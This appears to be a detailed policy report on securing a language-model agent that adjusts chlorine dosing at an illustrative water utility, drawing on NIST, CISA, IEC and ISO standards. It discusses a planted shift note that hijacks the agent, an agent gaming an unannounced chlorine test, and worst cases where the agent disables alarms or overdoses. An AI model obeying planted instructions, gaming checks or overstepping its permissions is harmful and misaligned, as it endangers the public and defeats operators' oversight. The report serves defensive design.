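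An organisation that applies AU-12 generates audit records for the events it has chosen to log, normally showing what happened, when, and which account was responsible. Such records of the night of the storm would be accurate but would give an investigator little help. In an illustrative alternative, the utility records the following for every change: the readings, forecasts and notes that the agent received, the model version, the instructions in force, and the chlorine level at the edge of town six hours later. This comes to about 73,000 records a year, which a computer can manage.

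Organisations that follow change control (CM-3) decide which changes need control, review them for security effects, approve or reject them, and keep records. With an agent, it is hard to decide what counts as a change. If every new set-point counted, someone would have to approve 200 a day, but if none did, the process would not cover the agent's decisions. It might also miss a supplier's update if the model runs on the supplier's own servers. *Illustration:* set-points within the agent's limits need no approval, but two people must approve any change to the limits. Before the utility accepts a new model or new instructions, it replays a set of past situations, including a storm, and compares the agent's choices with its earlier ones. NIST already warns, in the outline's entry for a neighbouring control on impact analysis, that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's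 behaviour.

With continuous monitoring (CA-7), an organisation chooses security metrics, tracks them, and checks regularly that its controls still work. These metrics could all look good even as water quality declined. For example, the utility could also test chlorine at the edge of town at unannounced times, and track the share of the agent's changes that the operator reverses and the time the agent spends at one of its limits. If chlorine there fell below 0.7 mg/L, the agent would be allowed only to give advice until an engineer had reviewed its recent decisions.

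For fail-safe procedures (SI-17), each organisation writes its own list of failures, typically including a lost connection, and a response to each. An agent that misjudges a storm would not count as a failure of this kind, because its software and connection are still working. As an illustration, the list might say that if the agent is silent for 15 minutes, or river conditions go outside the range in which the agent was tested, the PLC switches to a set-point of 1.2 mg/L and the operator receives an alarm. Switching off the agent must never stop the pump, and the PLC should not hold the last set-point, because that might be the agent's 0.6 mg/L.

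### Testing the adapted controls

NIST selects controls by starting from attacks, so its method has no obvious way to include a risk without an attacker. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) published a new draft of its attack list, this time focused on agents, with comments open until 18 December. The draft will probably help the drafters of the agent overlay deal with hijacking, but it will not help much with risks that involve no attacker, such as storms.

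NIST's own request for information was wider, covering both attacks and uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives, meaning goals their owner did not intend. Such a model is hard to fit under any of the overlays' three aims, confidentiality, integrity and availability. The utility had authorised the agent to change the set-point, so a bad set-point is not clearly a failure of integrity.

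Three earlier cases at the utility (the planted shift note, the storm and the gamed ten o'clock test) show how much the adapted controls would add.

| Control with its illustrative addition | Planted note | Storm | Gaming the morning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Limits how far and fast the dose falls | Blocks 0.6 mg/L if the river sensor works | Slows the swings |
| Input validation (SI-10) | Blocks the note unless it comes from a staff account | No effect | No effect |
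| Audit records (AU-12) | Reveal the note afterwards | Show what the agent knew | Show the daily pattern |
| Change control (CM-3) | No effect | May expose the weakness before an update | Little effect |
| Continuous monitoring (CA-7) | Detects low chlorine after a delay | Detects low chlorine after a delay | Detects it through unannounced tests |
| Fail-safe procedures (SI-17) | No effect | Apply if the river is outside the tested range | No effect |

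The additions clearly help in the two cases without an attacker, but most of that help depends on an engineer who understands water. The engineer has to set the level of cloudiness at which the floor rises, define the range of conditions for the tests, and know that a chlorine reading at the sampling tap may not represent the whole day. An overlay can require the utility to make these choices but cannot specify the values, because NIST writes for organisations of every kind and the right values depend on the river, the pipes and the season.

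The overlays address behaviour to a limited extent. The outline includes a control on quality metrics, and NIST adds that it does not expect organisations to deploy a model that misses the metrics they have set. This could become a requirement about the agent's decisions if an owner chose suitable metrics. However, the outline mainly discusses metrics for resilience against known types of attack.

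### Extend the controls or write separate standards?

NIST favours extending its existing frameworks. In its slides for the May session, it argues that controls for AI systems will "largely be similar" to those for other software, and that many organisations already know SP 800-53 and can use its existing assessment guidelines. In the April essay, NIST reports that stakeholders have consistently felt strongly that the Cyber AI Profile should build on what exists. However, people who comment on a cybersecurity profile are likely to work in cybersecurity, so this may not reflect the views of process engineers.

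Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarised the responses to the request for information and lists among the most repeated requests an overlay or profile for agents, a layer of fixed rules to enforce policy, and agent identities with limited credentials. All of these could fit within the present catalogue. Comments published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy call for risk-based, technology-neutral guidance and warn that frameworks will fall behind if they are seldom revised.

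The best argument for extending existing controls is that owners can apply them now. The utility's staff already know what AC-6 means, and an assessor already has a procedure for checking it. A new standard would need new training and new assessors, and probably years of drafting. In the meantime, the agent might run with too many permissions and too few records, both of which existing controls can correct.

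Few of the requests on the other side are for a complete replacement. Some commenters wanted the Cyber AI Profile to have its own section on agents. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft both said that current federal definitions of an incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, and asked for new ones. New definitions are a smaller step than a new standard, but the reason for requesting them applies to much more than incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, has since defined a control incident in a way that does not require an attacker.

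The strongest argument for separate standards concerns what assessors measure. Assessors of security controls mostly check whether a safeguard exists and works as its owner intended. To judge an agent's decisions, they would need to know how often those decisions are acceptable and under what conditions. The utility could pass an assessment of all six controls without anyone measuring this.

A filing from Princeton, as summarised by the Technology Policy Institute, argues that critical infrastructure needs reliability of between 99.9% and 99.999%, and calls for common protocols to evaluate it. If the water utility counted reliability per change, 99.9% would allow one unacceptable set-point every five days, and 99.999% one every 500 days. Which of these error rates a town could tolerate depends on how bad each error is and how soon someone corrects it. A catalogue of security controls does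 not provide for that judgement, though safety engineers routinely make similar ones.

The two positions are compatible: existing controls can cover the agent's access, records and updates, while a standard for the water sector sets the required performance and the conditions in which the agent must achieve it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a similar division for its incident guidance, in which one part would cover cybersecurity incidents and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The critical infrastructure profile could connect the two kinds of requirement, but only if NIST goes beyond general practices and asks each sector for numbers.

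## Where in an industrial system may an agent act, and with what permissions?

Government guidance recommends keeping a language-model agent in the business network, giving it copies of plant data, and leaving people to act on its advice. The guidance is voluntary, so a utility may still let an agent change set-points itself. The harm it could then do depends on what lies between it and the equipment, and on whether its permissions limit the size, speed and duration of its changes as well as its access.

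### What AI does at each level

The Purdue model sorts a plant's devices and networks into levels by their distance from the physical process. CISA and its eight partner agencies list established and potential uses of AI by Purdue level in their December 2025 guidance on AI in OT. The middle column below adds the water utility's equipment.

| Purdue level | At the water utility | Examples of AI use in the guidance |
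|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Chlorine analyser, dosing pump | The devices supply data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLC | Small predictive models detect local faults, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens, SCADA software | Predictive models find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian (a database of past readings) | Predictive models forecast maintenance needs, and AI makes recommendations to operators |
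| 4 and 5: business networks | Office, purchasing and billing computers | Agents and language models improve work processes, and AI analyses plant data for faults and attacks |

No language model changes a set-point in these examples. Most of the AI at levels 0 to 3 consists of predictive models. Language models appear at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the plant. The AI closest to controlling the process is at level 1 and consists of small models that were fully trained before installation. The water agent does not fit this pattern, because its set-point belongs to level 2.

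The table describes practice and does not prohibit anything. It may also soon be out of date, because suppliers now build AI into plant devices, some of which need an internet connection to work. A utility could buy a dosing controller for level 1 and find that its AI feature sends readings directly to the supplier's cloud. The agencies advise owners to ask where a product's models run and whether the product can work without a constant connection. They also want contracts to let the operator switch AI features on and off.

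### What the nine agencies advise

The agencies' firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false information.

Whether a chlorine set-point counts as a safety decision is debatable. The agencies use "safety" only for functional safety, so the utility might argue that the trip handles safety and the agent only tunes the process. But the agencies' definition lists systems that deliver chemical agents among the examples of OT that can hurt people, and too little chlorine can make a town ill. A cautious utility would have a fixed rule set the lowest dose for the conditions and let the agent choose a value above it, so the engineer who wrote the rule would already have made the safety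 decision for the night of the storm.

The agencies prefer the plant to push readings out to a separate AI system, so that the AI has no standing connection into the plant that an attacker could exploit. If readings must go to the business network, they recommend one-way transfer through a holding area that staff can audit.

The guidance also advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop (a person who must approve an action before it happens). This is because of the danger to people and the chance that an AI system will respond too slowly for the process. The guidance adds that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It does not rule out such control or specify how much is too much.

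Owners will find few standards to follow. The agencies say that international technical standards for AI mostly suit IT environments, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for infrastructure. They list three documents from the European standards body ETSI on securing AI, and tell owners to judge how well current standards apply to their own plants.

Any action under the guidance is voluntary, according to its disclaimer. NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, summarises the guidance's advice on adoption as integrating AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks, a judgement the utility would make itself.

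### Zones and conduits

A Purdue level describes what equipment does, while a zone in IEC 62443 reflects how much protection the equipment needs, so two computers at the same level can belong to different zones. For each conduit between zones, the owner decides which devices may communicate, in which direction, and with what kinds of messages.

The water utility might start with four zones: the office network, a buffer network between the office and the plant, the control equipment, and the trip. The agent should have its own fifth zone because it reads weather forecasts and shift notes, either of which could contain a planted instruction, and nothing else near the pumps needs to read them.

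CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), co-written with four other US departments and agencies, gives more detail on how to build such boundaries. A zero-trust system checks each access request against the requester's identity, the context and the risk, even if the request comes from a device inside the network. CISA and its co-authors warn that applying the office version to OT wholesale is neither reasonable nor feasible.

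Three of their recommendations matter particularly for an agent. Plant systems should mainly send data out and accept few inbound connections, which a data diode (hardware that passes data in only one direction) can enforce. Safety systems should be in a separate segment from control systems. Owners can also set read and write permissions for individual values inside a PLC, so an account might read a pump's speed but not change it. These protections can fail if staff misconfigure the network or write access rules that are too permissive.

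Zero-trust designers assume that a breach has already happened. For an agent, the equivalent is to assume that it will one day send the worst command its permissions allow. The designer does not need to know whether the cause will be a note planted by an attacker, a loophole in the agent's goal or an unfamiliar storm.

### Three designs for the water agent

The utility could connect its agent in three ways. The comparison assumes that the control-room screen accepts only set-points between 0.5 and 2.0 mg/L.

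| Design | How a decision reaches the pump | Worst action the agent could take | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only advice | The operator reads a recommendation and enters the set-point | It recommends 0.5 mg/L on the night of the storm, with a convincing reason | The operator's judgement and the range the screen accepts |
| Checking gateway | A simple program tests the proposed set-point against fixed rules and passes it to the PLC | It lowers the set-point to the floor as fast as the rules allow, and keeps it there | The gateway's rules |
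| Direct control | The agent writes to the PLC itself | It stops the pump and disables the alarms | The trip would stop an overdose, but nothing automatic would restart the pump |

**Read-only advice.** The plant sends readings to the agent through a data diode, so nothing the agent transmits can reach the equipment. The agent can still do harm by giving the operator bad advice, or by raising so many false alarms that the operator misses a real one, a risk the nine agencies include in their guidance. It could also leak what it reads. In the PLCBench tests, attacking agents reached their harmful goal more often when they had a detailed view of the process. The utility should therefore export only the readings the agent needs and withhold network diagrams and control logic, which the agencies say are of lasting value to attackers.

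**Checking gateway.** Suppose the gateway enforces the limits suggested earlier for least privilege: 0.1 mg/L per change, 0.3 mg/L in any hour, and a floor of 1.0 mg/L while the river is cloudy. The set-point starts at 1.2 mg/L, and the agent tries to lower it every seven minutes. On the night of the storm, the agent would have to stop at 1.0 mg/L if the river sensor was working. If the sensor wrongly reported clear water, the agent could make three cuts in the first quarter of an hour, three more an hour later, and reach 0.5 mg/L after two hours. Water with that dose would start to reach the edge of town about six hours later. The gateway should at least treat a missing river reading as a cloudy one.

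This design needs a route into the plant, which the agencies would rather avoid. The utility can restrict this route by placing the gateway in the control zone and having it collect proposals from the buffer network. The gateway then opens every connection itself and can reject anything except a single number in a fixed format. A later section covers how such a checker should work while the agent runs.

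**Direct control.** A PLC may let a connected computer change many values, including the pump speed, the alarm thresholds and the scaling of the analyser's signal. An agent with this access could stop the pump, and the trip would not respond. If the agent could also reach the trip, it could raise the 3.0 mg/L threshold and then overdose the town. Safety standards therefore require protection equipment to be independent of the controls. If the PLC supports permissions on individual values, these would prevent the worst of these actions, but the agent could still move the set-point from 2.0 to 0.5 mg/L in one step.

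Direct control benefits the utility very little, because the PLC already handles the fast corrections and a gateway can easily pass on 200 changes a day.

### Whose authority does the agent use?

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an existing login. If the water agent used the operator's account, the log would show the operator making 200 changes a day, and an investigator could not tell the operator's decisions from the agent's. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes this kind of credential sharing as common among people who use agents. The nine agencies want logs to identify AI separately from people and ordinary machines.

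The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA, NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, which the agent proves with its own cryptographic keys. Under this guidance, the owner keeps a register of approved agents, periodically compares it with the agents that are running, and refuses access to any agent or key not listed. No agent may change its own privileges.

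Credentials should also be short-lived. Many agents use a fixed key or token, and anyone who obtains it can use it too, often for months. NIST notes that people leave such keys in configuration files and logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, and new ones for each high-impact action.

An agent usually acts on someone's behalf and should have less authority than that person. The operator is allowed to stop the dosing pump in an emergency, but the agent doesn't need that permission. At the start of each shift, the operator could authorise the agent to adjust the set-point until the shift ends. The log would name the agent and the operator who authorised it. If the agent hands part of its task to a second agent, the second agent should receive even less authority.

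Without such limits, an agent can become a "confused deputy", the security term for a trusted program that someone with few privileges manipulates into using its greater privileges for them. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to "clean up the firewall logs" as well. The agent has permission to delete the logs, so it does, even though the insider had no right to give that order. The planted shift note works the same way, by getting the agent to change a chlorine dose that the note's writer cannot change.

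Separating roles would help, and the six agencies suggest distinct ones such as "Reader" and "Actuator". At the utility, a reader agent could read the notes and forecasts and fill in a short form with the expected rainfall, the water temperature and any equipment out of service. An actuator agent would propose set-points from the form and the plant's readings, and would never see the notes. A planted note could still cause the reader to enter a false rainfall figure, but any instructions in the note could not reach the actuator.

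The six agencies wrote this advice for IT environments, so some of it needs changing before it suits a plant. They recommend that a central service check an agent's identity and authority at every request. But CISA's zero-trust guide tells plants to keep IT and OT identity systems separate and to design each zone so that it can run without outside networks. If the water agent had to consult a server in the office before each change, a broken cable would stop it from working.

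The utility can reconcile the two by putting the check in the gateway, inside the plant, and giving the agent a separate credential for it. This also works with old controllers, many of which cannot verify an identity themselves. If the check fails or the permission expires, the agent loses access, the PLC switches to its standard set-point of 1.2 mg/L, and the pump keeps running. The operator needs an emergency login that still works in either case, and the zero-trust guide requires one.

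NIST may eventually publish worked examples of agent identity and authorization, but probably not for industrial plants. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents. It lists three possible uses: office work, cybersecurity and software development. The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the comments, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still describes the project as "potential".

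### Limits on value, rate and time

One reader of NIST's post objected that permissions control how far an agent can reach but not what it does there. That is true of most office permissions, which let a program either edit a file or not. A plant can do better, because much of what an agent does there is a change to a number. Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise owners to limit agents to the exact resources, operations and timeframes they need. For the water agent, an illustrative permission might read:

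- **Access:** read the chlorine, flow and river measurements, and propose one value, the chlorine set-point.
- **Value:** stay between 0.5 and 2.0 mg/L, and at or above 1.0 mg/L when the river is cloudy or its sensor is silent.
- **Rate:** change the set-point by at most 0.1 mg/L at a time and 0.3 mg/L in any hour.
- **Time:** stop at the end of the shift unless the next operator renews the permission, and spend no more than three hours a day below 0.8 mg/L.

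Without the three-hour allowance, an agent could obey the value and rate limits and still hold the set-point at 0.5 mg/L all night if the river sensor wrongly reported clear water. With the allowance, the gateway would return the set-point to 1.2 mg/L after three hours, so the town would receive three hours of weakly treated water instead of a whole night's. The allowance has to be a daily total, or the agent could start lowering the set-point again straight away. The operator would have to extend it on days when a low dose is right.

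Booth and colleagues ask how an owner can establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions are hard to predict. This is a serious problem in an office, where an assistant may need a new file or program at any moment. It is easier to solve at the water plant, because the utility knows in advance that the agent will only need to change the set-point, even though nobody can predict which value it will choose. Choosing the numerical limits on that value is harder and, as with the control overlays, remains a job for the utility's engineers.

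### What read-only rules cost

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until standards mature, they want owners to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. Dosing a town's water is not a low-risk task, so the guidance, taken literally, would rule out the gateway as well as direct control. Even using an agent for advice would be doubtful if the operator came to depend on it.

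Operators have a reasonable case against such a strict rule. The utility bought its agent to make many small adjustments as conditions change. Reviewing 200 recommendations a day at two minutes each would take an operator six hours and 40 minutes. The operator would ignore most of them or accept them without much thought, and the utility would lose either the savings or the protection. A read-only rule can also make the water less safe. An agent that detects rising organic matter in the river at four in the morning cannot raise the dose, and the one person who can may be dealing with a broken pump.

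The benefit lost by restricting an agent to read-only access depends on the task. The nine agencies work through a fictional case in which AI predicts failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The owner hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Staff have weeks to act on the predictions, much longer than chlorine dosing allows, so the system could meet these targets without sending the generator any commands.

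The agencies also tell owners to check whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. At the utility, a conventional optimiser might make the routine adjustments, and the language model might read the forecasts and notes and advise the operator about unusual conditions. This would keep much of the saving and make the automatic changes easier to check.

If the utility still wants the agent to act, it can give the agent more freedom in the less dangerous direction. The gateway could let the agent raise the set-point to 2.0 mg/L at once, since a mistake would mostly waste chlorine and the water would remain within its limits. Reductions would stay slow, and any reduction below 1.0 mg/L would need the operator's approval. The agent could then respond to the storm at four in the morning, and the operator would review only the few changes that could leave homes with too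 little chlorine. At a plant where overdosing is the greater danger, the engineer would give the agent more freedom to lower the set-point than to raise it.

The utility could reach that point by following the six agencies' advice to start with little access and autonomy, and to use continuous evaluation to decide when to grant more or take some back. It could run the agent in read-only mode through a full year of storms, droughts and cold spells, and compare the agent's recommendations with what the operators did and with the chlorine levels measured at the edge of town. If the record is good, the agent can move to the gateway, with tight limits at first. A year without a serious storm would justify less freedom, even if the agent had done well.

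## What do safety standards add that security standards lack?

Safety engineers start from the harm that equipment could do and work back to the protection it needs. This suits the water agent, because a harmful set-point does the same damage whether or not anyone has attacked the plant. However, the best-known safety scale grades how reliably protective equipment works, not whether an agent chooses good set-points. Newer standards come closer to assessing those choices, but they focus on cars and machine learning and hardly address general-purpose agents.

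### Hazards, safe states and independent protection

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety in electrical, electronic and programmable equipment. Some industries have their own versions, such as ISO 26262 for cars. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), engineers who follow these standards first identify situations that could endanger life and assess how dangerous each is. For the most dangerous, they use further methods to avoid systematic errors, such as design mistakes. They also calculate whether random component faults will be rare enough.

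ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, takes its main definitions from IEC 61508. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and engineers reduce it until it is tolerable. In order of preference, they design the danger out, add guards and protective devices, and give users information. The utility could choose a dosing pump too small to overdose the town, add a trip, and put a warning in the operating manual. An instruction in the agent's prompt never to go below 1.0 mg/L during a storm is closest to the warning, because it protects the town only if the agent follows it.

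A state is safe only with respect to a particular hazard. The safe state is a stopped pump if the utility's pump is overdosing, but a pump running at the standard set-point of 1.2 mg/L if the water has too little chlorine. The trip at 3.0 mg/L therefore stops the overdosing but leaves the water with too little chlorine if nobody restarts the pump. A safety engineer would ask how long the town can go without dosing. The trip could also close the plant's outlet valve, so that the town draws on treated water from a storage tank. If the tank holds eight hours' supply, the operator has that long to get the pump working.

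Protection must also be independent of the equipment whose failure it guards against. Suppose the PLC and the trip shared one chlorine analyser, and it stuck at 0.4 mg/L. The PLC would keep adding chlorine, and the trip would never detect the overdose. The checking gateway has a similar weakness, because one dirty river sensor could give a false reading to both the agent and the rule that raises the minimum dose. The utility could reduce this risk with a second sensor upstream, or with a rule that also raises the minimum after heavy rain.

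### Two scales from 1 to 4

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and IEC 62443 has four security levels. The failure targets below come from a summary by the software company itemis. The lecture notes *OT Security Notes* (2026) describe the two lower security levels, and PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* describes the two higher ones.

| Level | Safety: chance of failing when needed, for protection that rarely has to act | Safety: dangerous failures per hour, for protection that acts often or constantly | Security: what the protection should withstand |
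|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Attack by simple means, with limited resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Sophisticated attack, with moderate resources, skills in industrial systems and moderate motivation |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Sophisticated attack, with extended resources, skills in industrial systems and high motivation |

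"Rarely" here means no more than once a year, as the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs notes in its own version of the targets.

The utility can work out which SIL its trip needs. Suppose that without a trip, a fault would overdose the town about once every five years, and the utility will tolerate one overdose in 1,000 years. The trip may then fail at most once in 200 times it has to act, a probability of 0.005, which falls within SIL 2. A trip that only just reached SIL 2 would fail about once in 100 times and allow an overdose about every 500 years, so the utility should specify the probability as well as the level.

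An agent can invalidate this calculation without altering the trip. If it often holds the set-point at 2.0 mg/L, a pump surge that used to be harmless may take the concentration to 3.0. Suppose the trip has to act four times a year instead of once in five years, and still fails once in 200 times. The town can then expect an overdose every 50 years instead of every 1,000. Because the trip would act more than once a year, engineers would also have to judge it by the hourly targets.

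Security levels don't allow a similar calculation. Owners consider both risk and threat when they set a target level, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but the level itself describes an attacker. PERA objects that this makes a security risk hard to compare with other risks a company could spend money to reduce.

Neither scale would have helped on the night of the storm, because the agent could still have chosen 0.6 mg/L with a SIL 4 trip and a network at security level 4. The trip would be extremely reliable against an overdose, and the network might keep out a foreign intelligence service.

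The agent itself would probably not meet even the lowest SIL. The least demanding hourly target is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Even at 99.999% reliability per change, the highest figure considered earlier, the agent would choose about eight unacceptable set-points in that time. The comparison is rough, because many bad set-points would do no harm before someone corrected them.

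A more basic problem is that the numerical targets in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures, as itemis explains. Faults in a specification or in software are systematic, and engineers cannot meaningfully assign them a probability. The standard therefore also sets requirements for the development process at each safety integrity level (SIL).

ISO/IEC defines a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that only a change to the design, procedures or similar factors can remove. An agent's bad decision is more like this than like the failure of a worn-out part, because it may recur in the next storm. But the agent's built-in randomness means it may also choose correctly next time, so the decision fits neither category well. Development methods for avoiding systematic failures also need a specification to check the software against. The utility has only a general goal, and ISO/IEC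 lists the lack of a specification as the first problem in testing AI for safety.

### Harm from equipment that works as designed

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm that can occur even when nothing has broken. Its subject is "the absence of unreasonable risk due to a hazard caused by functional insufficiencies". The insufficiency may be in what the designers specified or in how well the electronic parts perform. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco is an example, because it was doing what its designers intended, which was to pull over after a collision.

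The utility could use the same distinction to investigate the agent's behaviour during the storm. If the agent's instructions never mentioned organic matter, the specification was insufficient, and the utility should rewrite it. If the instructions were adequate and the agent had the river readings but misjudged them, its performance was insufficient. In that case, more detailed instructions might not help, and the utility might have to change the model or restrict when the agent may act.

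The standard covers only road vehicles, so the utility could borrow its reasoning but could not claim to comply with it. It also excludes established functions such as airbags, for which engineers already have trusted design and test methods. ISO listed a second edition as a working draft on 3 July 2026.

TR 5469 covers AI in functional safety across industries. According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it. It explains the risks and the available methods but, as a technical report, does not set requirements. Its scope includes using conventional safety functions to protect equipment controlled by AI, as the utility does.

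TR 5469 classifies AI by its effect on a safety function, which achieves or maintains a safe state for a specific hazardous event. At usage level A, AI is part of the safety system. At level B, engineers use AI only to develop that system. At level C, AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, separation prevents any effect. Levels A and B each divide in two according to whether the AI can lead to automated decisions.

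The water agent appears to belong at level C. ISO/IEC's example for that level is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. But the trip protects only against overdoses. Without a fixed minimum dose, only the agent keeps chlorine high enough during a storm, and an assessor could reasonably place the agent at A1, the level for automated decisions within a safety system. If the gateway enforces a minimum, simple software does that job and the agent returns to level C. The utility can therefore avoid the hardest safety questions about the agent by giving it less responsibility.

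Usage levels do not measure how much harm a system could do. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a German commentary, criticises the scheme for ignoring the actual risk from the system as a whole and its application. An agent that adjusts the chlorine in an ornamental fountain could have the same usage level as one that doses a town's water.

TR 5469 also considers whether engineers can develop the AI under existing safety standards. If they cannot show this directly, ISO/IEC suggests deriving acceptance criteria for each of three stages, the model's creation, validation and execution. The utility would find the first stage difficult, because the supplier created the model and may not reveal what data it used. The utility needs to know whether that data covered storms, because ISO/IEC warns that a model can be wrong about important cases missing from its training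 data, and that further learning may overemphasise common conditions at the expense of rare, critical ones.

TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is intended to turn this guidance into requirements. The British standards body BSI says in *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements* that existing cross-industry safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI harder for companies to adopt. BSI also says that a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series. Part 1 contains the requirements, and the German standards body DIN says in *Artificial intelligence* that users should combine them with existing safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

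TS 22440 applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, so it covers a language-model agent. According to its scope statement, however, it gives specific detail only for machine learning in general. The utility would still have to work out what the requirements mean for software that reads shift notes and takes its goal in ordinary language.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), covers AI in production road vehicles. It addresses undesired behaviour that results from hardware errors, systematic errors or "output insufficiencies" in AI. The last term describes the agent's 0.6 mg/L well, but a water plant is outside the document's scope. The document focuses on machine learning without going into specific methods. Its contents list includes a section on deriving safety requirements for supervised learning, in which developers train a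 model on examples with known answers, but the utility has no list of correct set-points for every kind of storm.

On 10 February 2026, ISO decided to revise ISO/PAS 8800. As of 3 March, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the first in a planned series of full ISO standards, was still a proposal.

### A hazard analysis of the water agent

The utility can analyse its agent without waiting for these standards by using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA suits an agent because analysts use it to look for unsafe commands as well as broken parts.

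The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. Here the loss is illness in the town. The hazards are water reaching homes with less than 0.5 mg/L of chlorine, more than 2.0 mg/L, or harmful by-products, which form when chlorine reacts with organic matter.

The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The operator supervises the agent, the agent proposes set-points to the gateway, the gateway passes acceptable ones to the PLC, and the PLC runs the pump. The river sensor and outlet analyser report almost at once, but the analyser at the edge of town measures water that left the plant six hours earlier.

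Next, the analyst takes each command and asks when it would be unsafe to give it, not to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to keep it in force too long. Older hazard studies use similar prompts, such as the guide words "more", "less", "early" and "late" that Pepperl+Fuchs lists. The water agent has only one command, a change of set-point. The numbers below are invented, like the rest of the example.

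| The change is unsafe if it is | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The agent lowers the set-point to 0.6 mg/L while storm water enters the plant | The gateway rejects set-points below 1.0 mg/L while the river is cloudy or its sensor is silent |
| Not given | The set-point is already 0.7 mg/L when the storm begins, and the agent leaves it there | The gateway itself raises the set-point to at least 1.0 mg/L within 15 minutes of the river turning cloudy |
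| Given too early | The river clears and the agent lowers the set-point at once, but storm water takes another four hours to pass through the plant | The 1.0 mg/L minimum stays in force for five hours after the river clears |
| Given too late | In a heatwave, chlorine breaks down faster in the pipes, but the agent waits for a low reading at the edge of town | In replays of past heatwaves, the agent must raise the dose when the water warms, before that reading falls |
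| Held too long | The agent keeps the set-point at 2.0 mg/L for days after a storm, and by-products build up | The operator receives an alarm after 12 hours above 1.8 mg/L |

The gateway's design already included the first requirement. The second covers the case where the agent makes no proposal, which a rule that only tests proposals would miss. The fifth qualifies the earlier suggestion that the agent could raise the dose freely, because a high dose mostly wastes chlorine over an hour but may do harm over a week. An alarm is better than an automatic cut, which could leave the water underdosed if another storm arrived.

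Unlike the other requirements, the heatwave requirement is hard to enforce with simple software. The agent has to act in time, so the utility needs evidence of how the agent behaves as well as a rule in the gateway. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measures such as the rate of unsafe actions as evidence for this kind of safety analysis.

In the last step, the analyst looks for reasons each unsafe command might occur. The agent might lower the dose during the storm because it gives too much weight to cost, because the river sensor is dirty, because a supplier's update changed its judgement, or because it read a planted note. The gateway's minimum would protect the town in all of these cases except the dirty sensor.

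STPA does not produce a probability, so the utility cannot use it to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The results also depend on what the analysts know. Someone who did not know how long water stays in the plant would miss the third example. The table is short only because the agent has one command. If the agent could write to 300 values in the PLC, the analysts would have to ask the same questions about all 300, and then consider combinations. For a general-purpose agent that can use any tool on a computer, they could not list the commands in advance. Narrow permissions are therefore useful before the agent starts work, because they make this analysis possible.

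### Where safety and security conflict

The committee behind IEC 62443 first considered using IT security standards for industrial equipment but, according to the certification body ISASecure, soon found that they were not enough to ensure safety and reliability as well as security. Some tension between safety and security remains, and AI agents make it worse.

**Isolating a suspect component.** Suppose that during the storm, the utility's monitoring software finds the PLC sending data to an unknown address. Security staff would normally disconnect a suspect computer before an intruder could go further. But switching off the PLC would stop the pump, and unplugging only its network cable would leave it dosing, perhaps at a level the intruder chose. The utility could keep a spare PLC with a verified program and a set-point of 1.2 mg/L, connected only to the pump and an analyser. Staff could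 then isolate the first PLC without stopping treatment for long.

The agent should be easier to isolate, because the pump can run without it. But a fixed dose of 1.2 mg/L may be too low in a severe storm, and an operator who has left the dosing to the agent for two years may not know what dose to set instead. The utility should choose a storm dose in advance and have operators practise running the plant without the agent.

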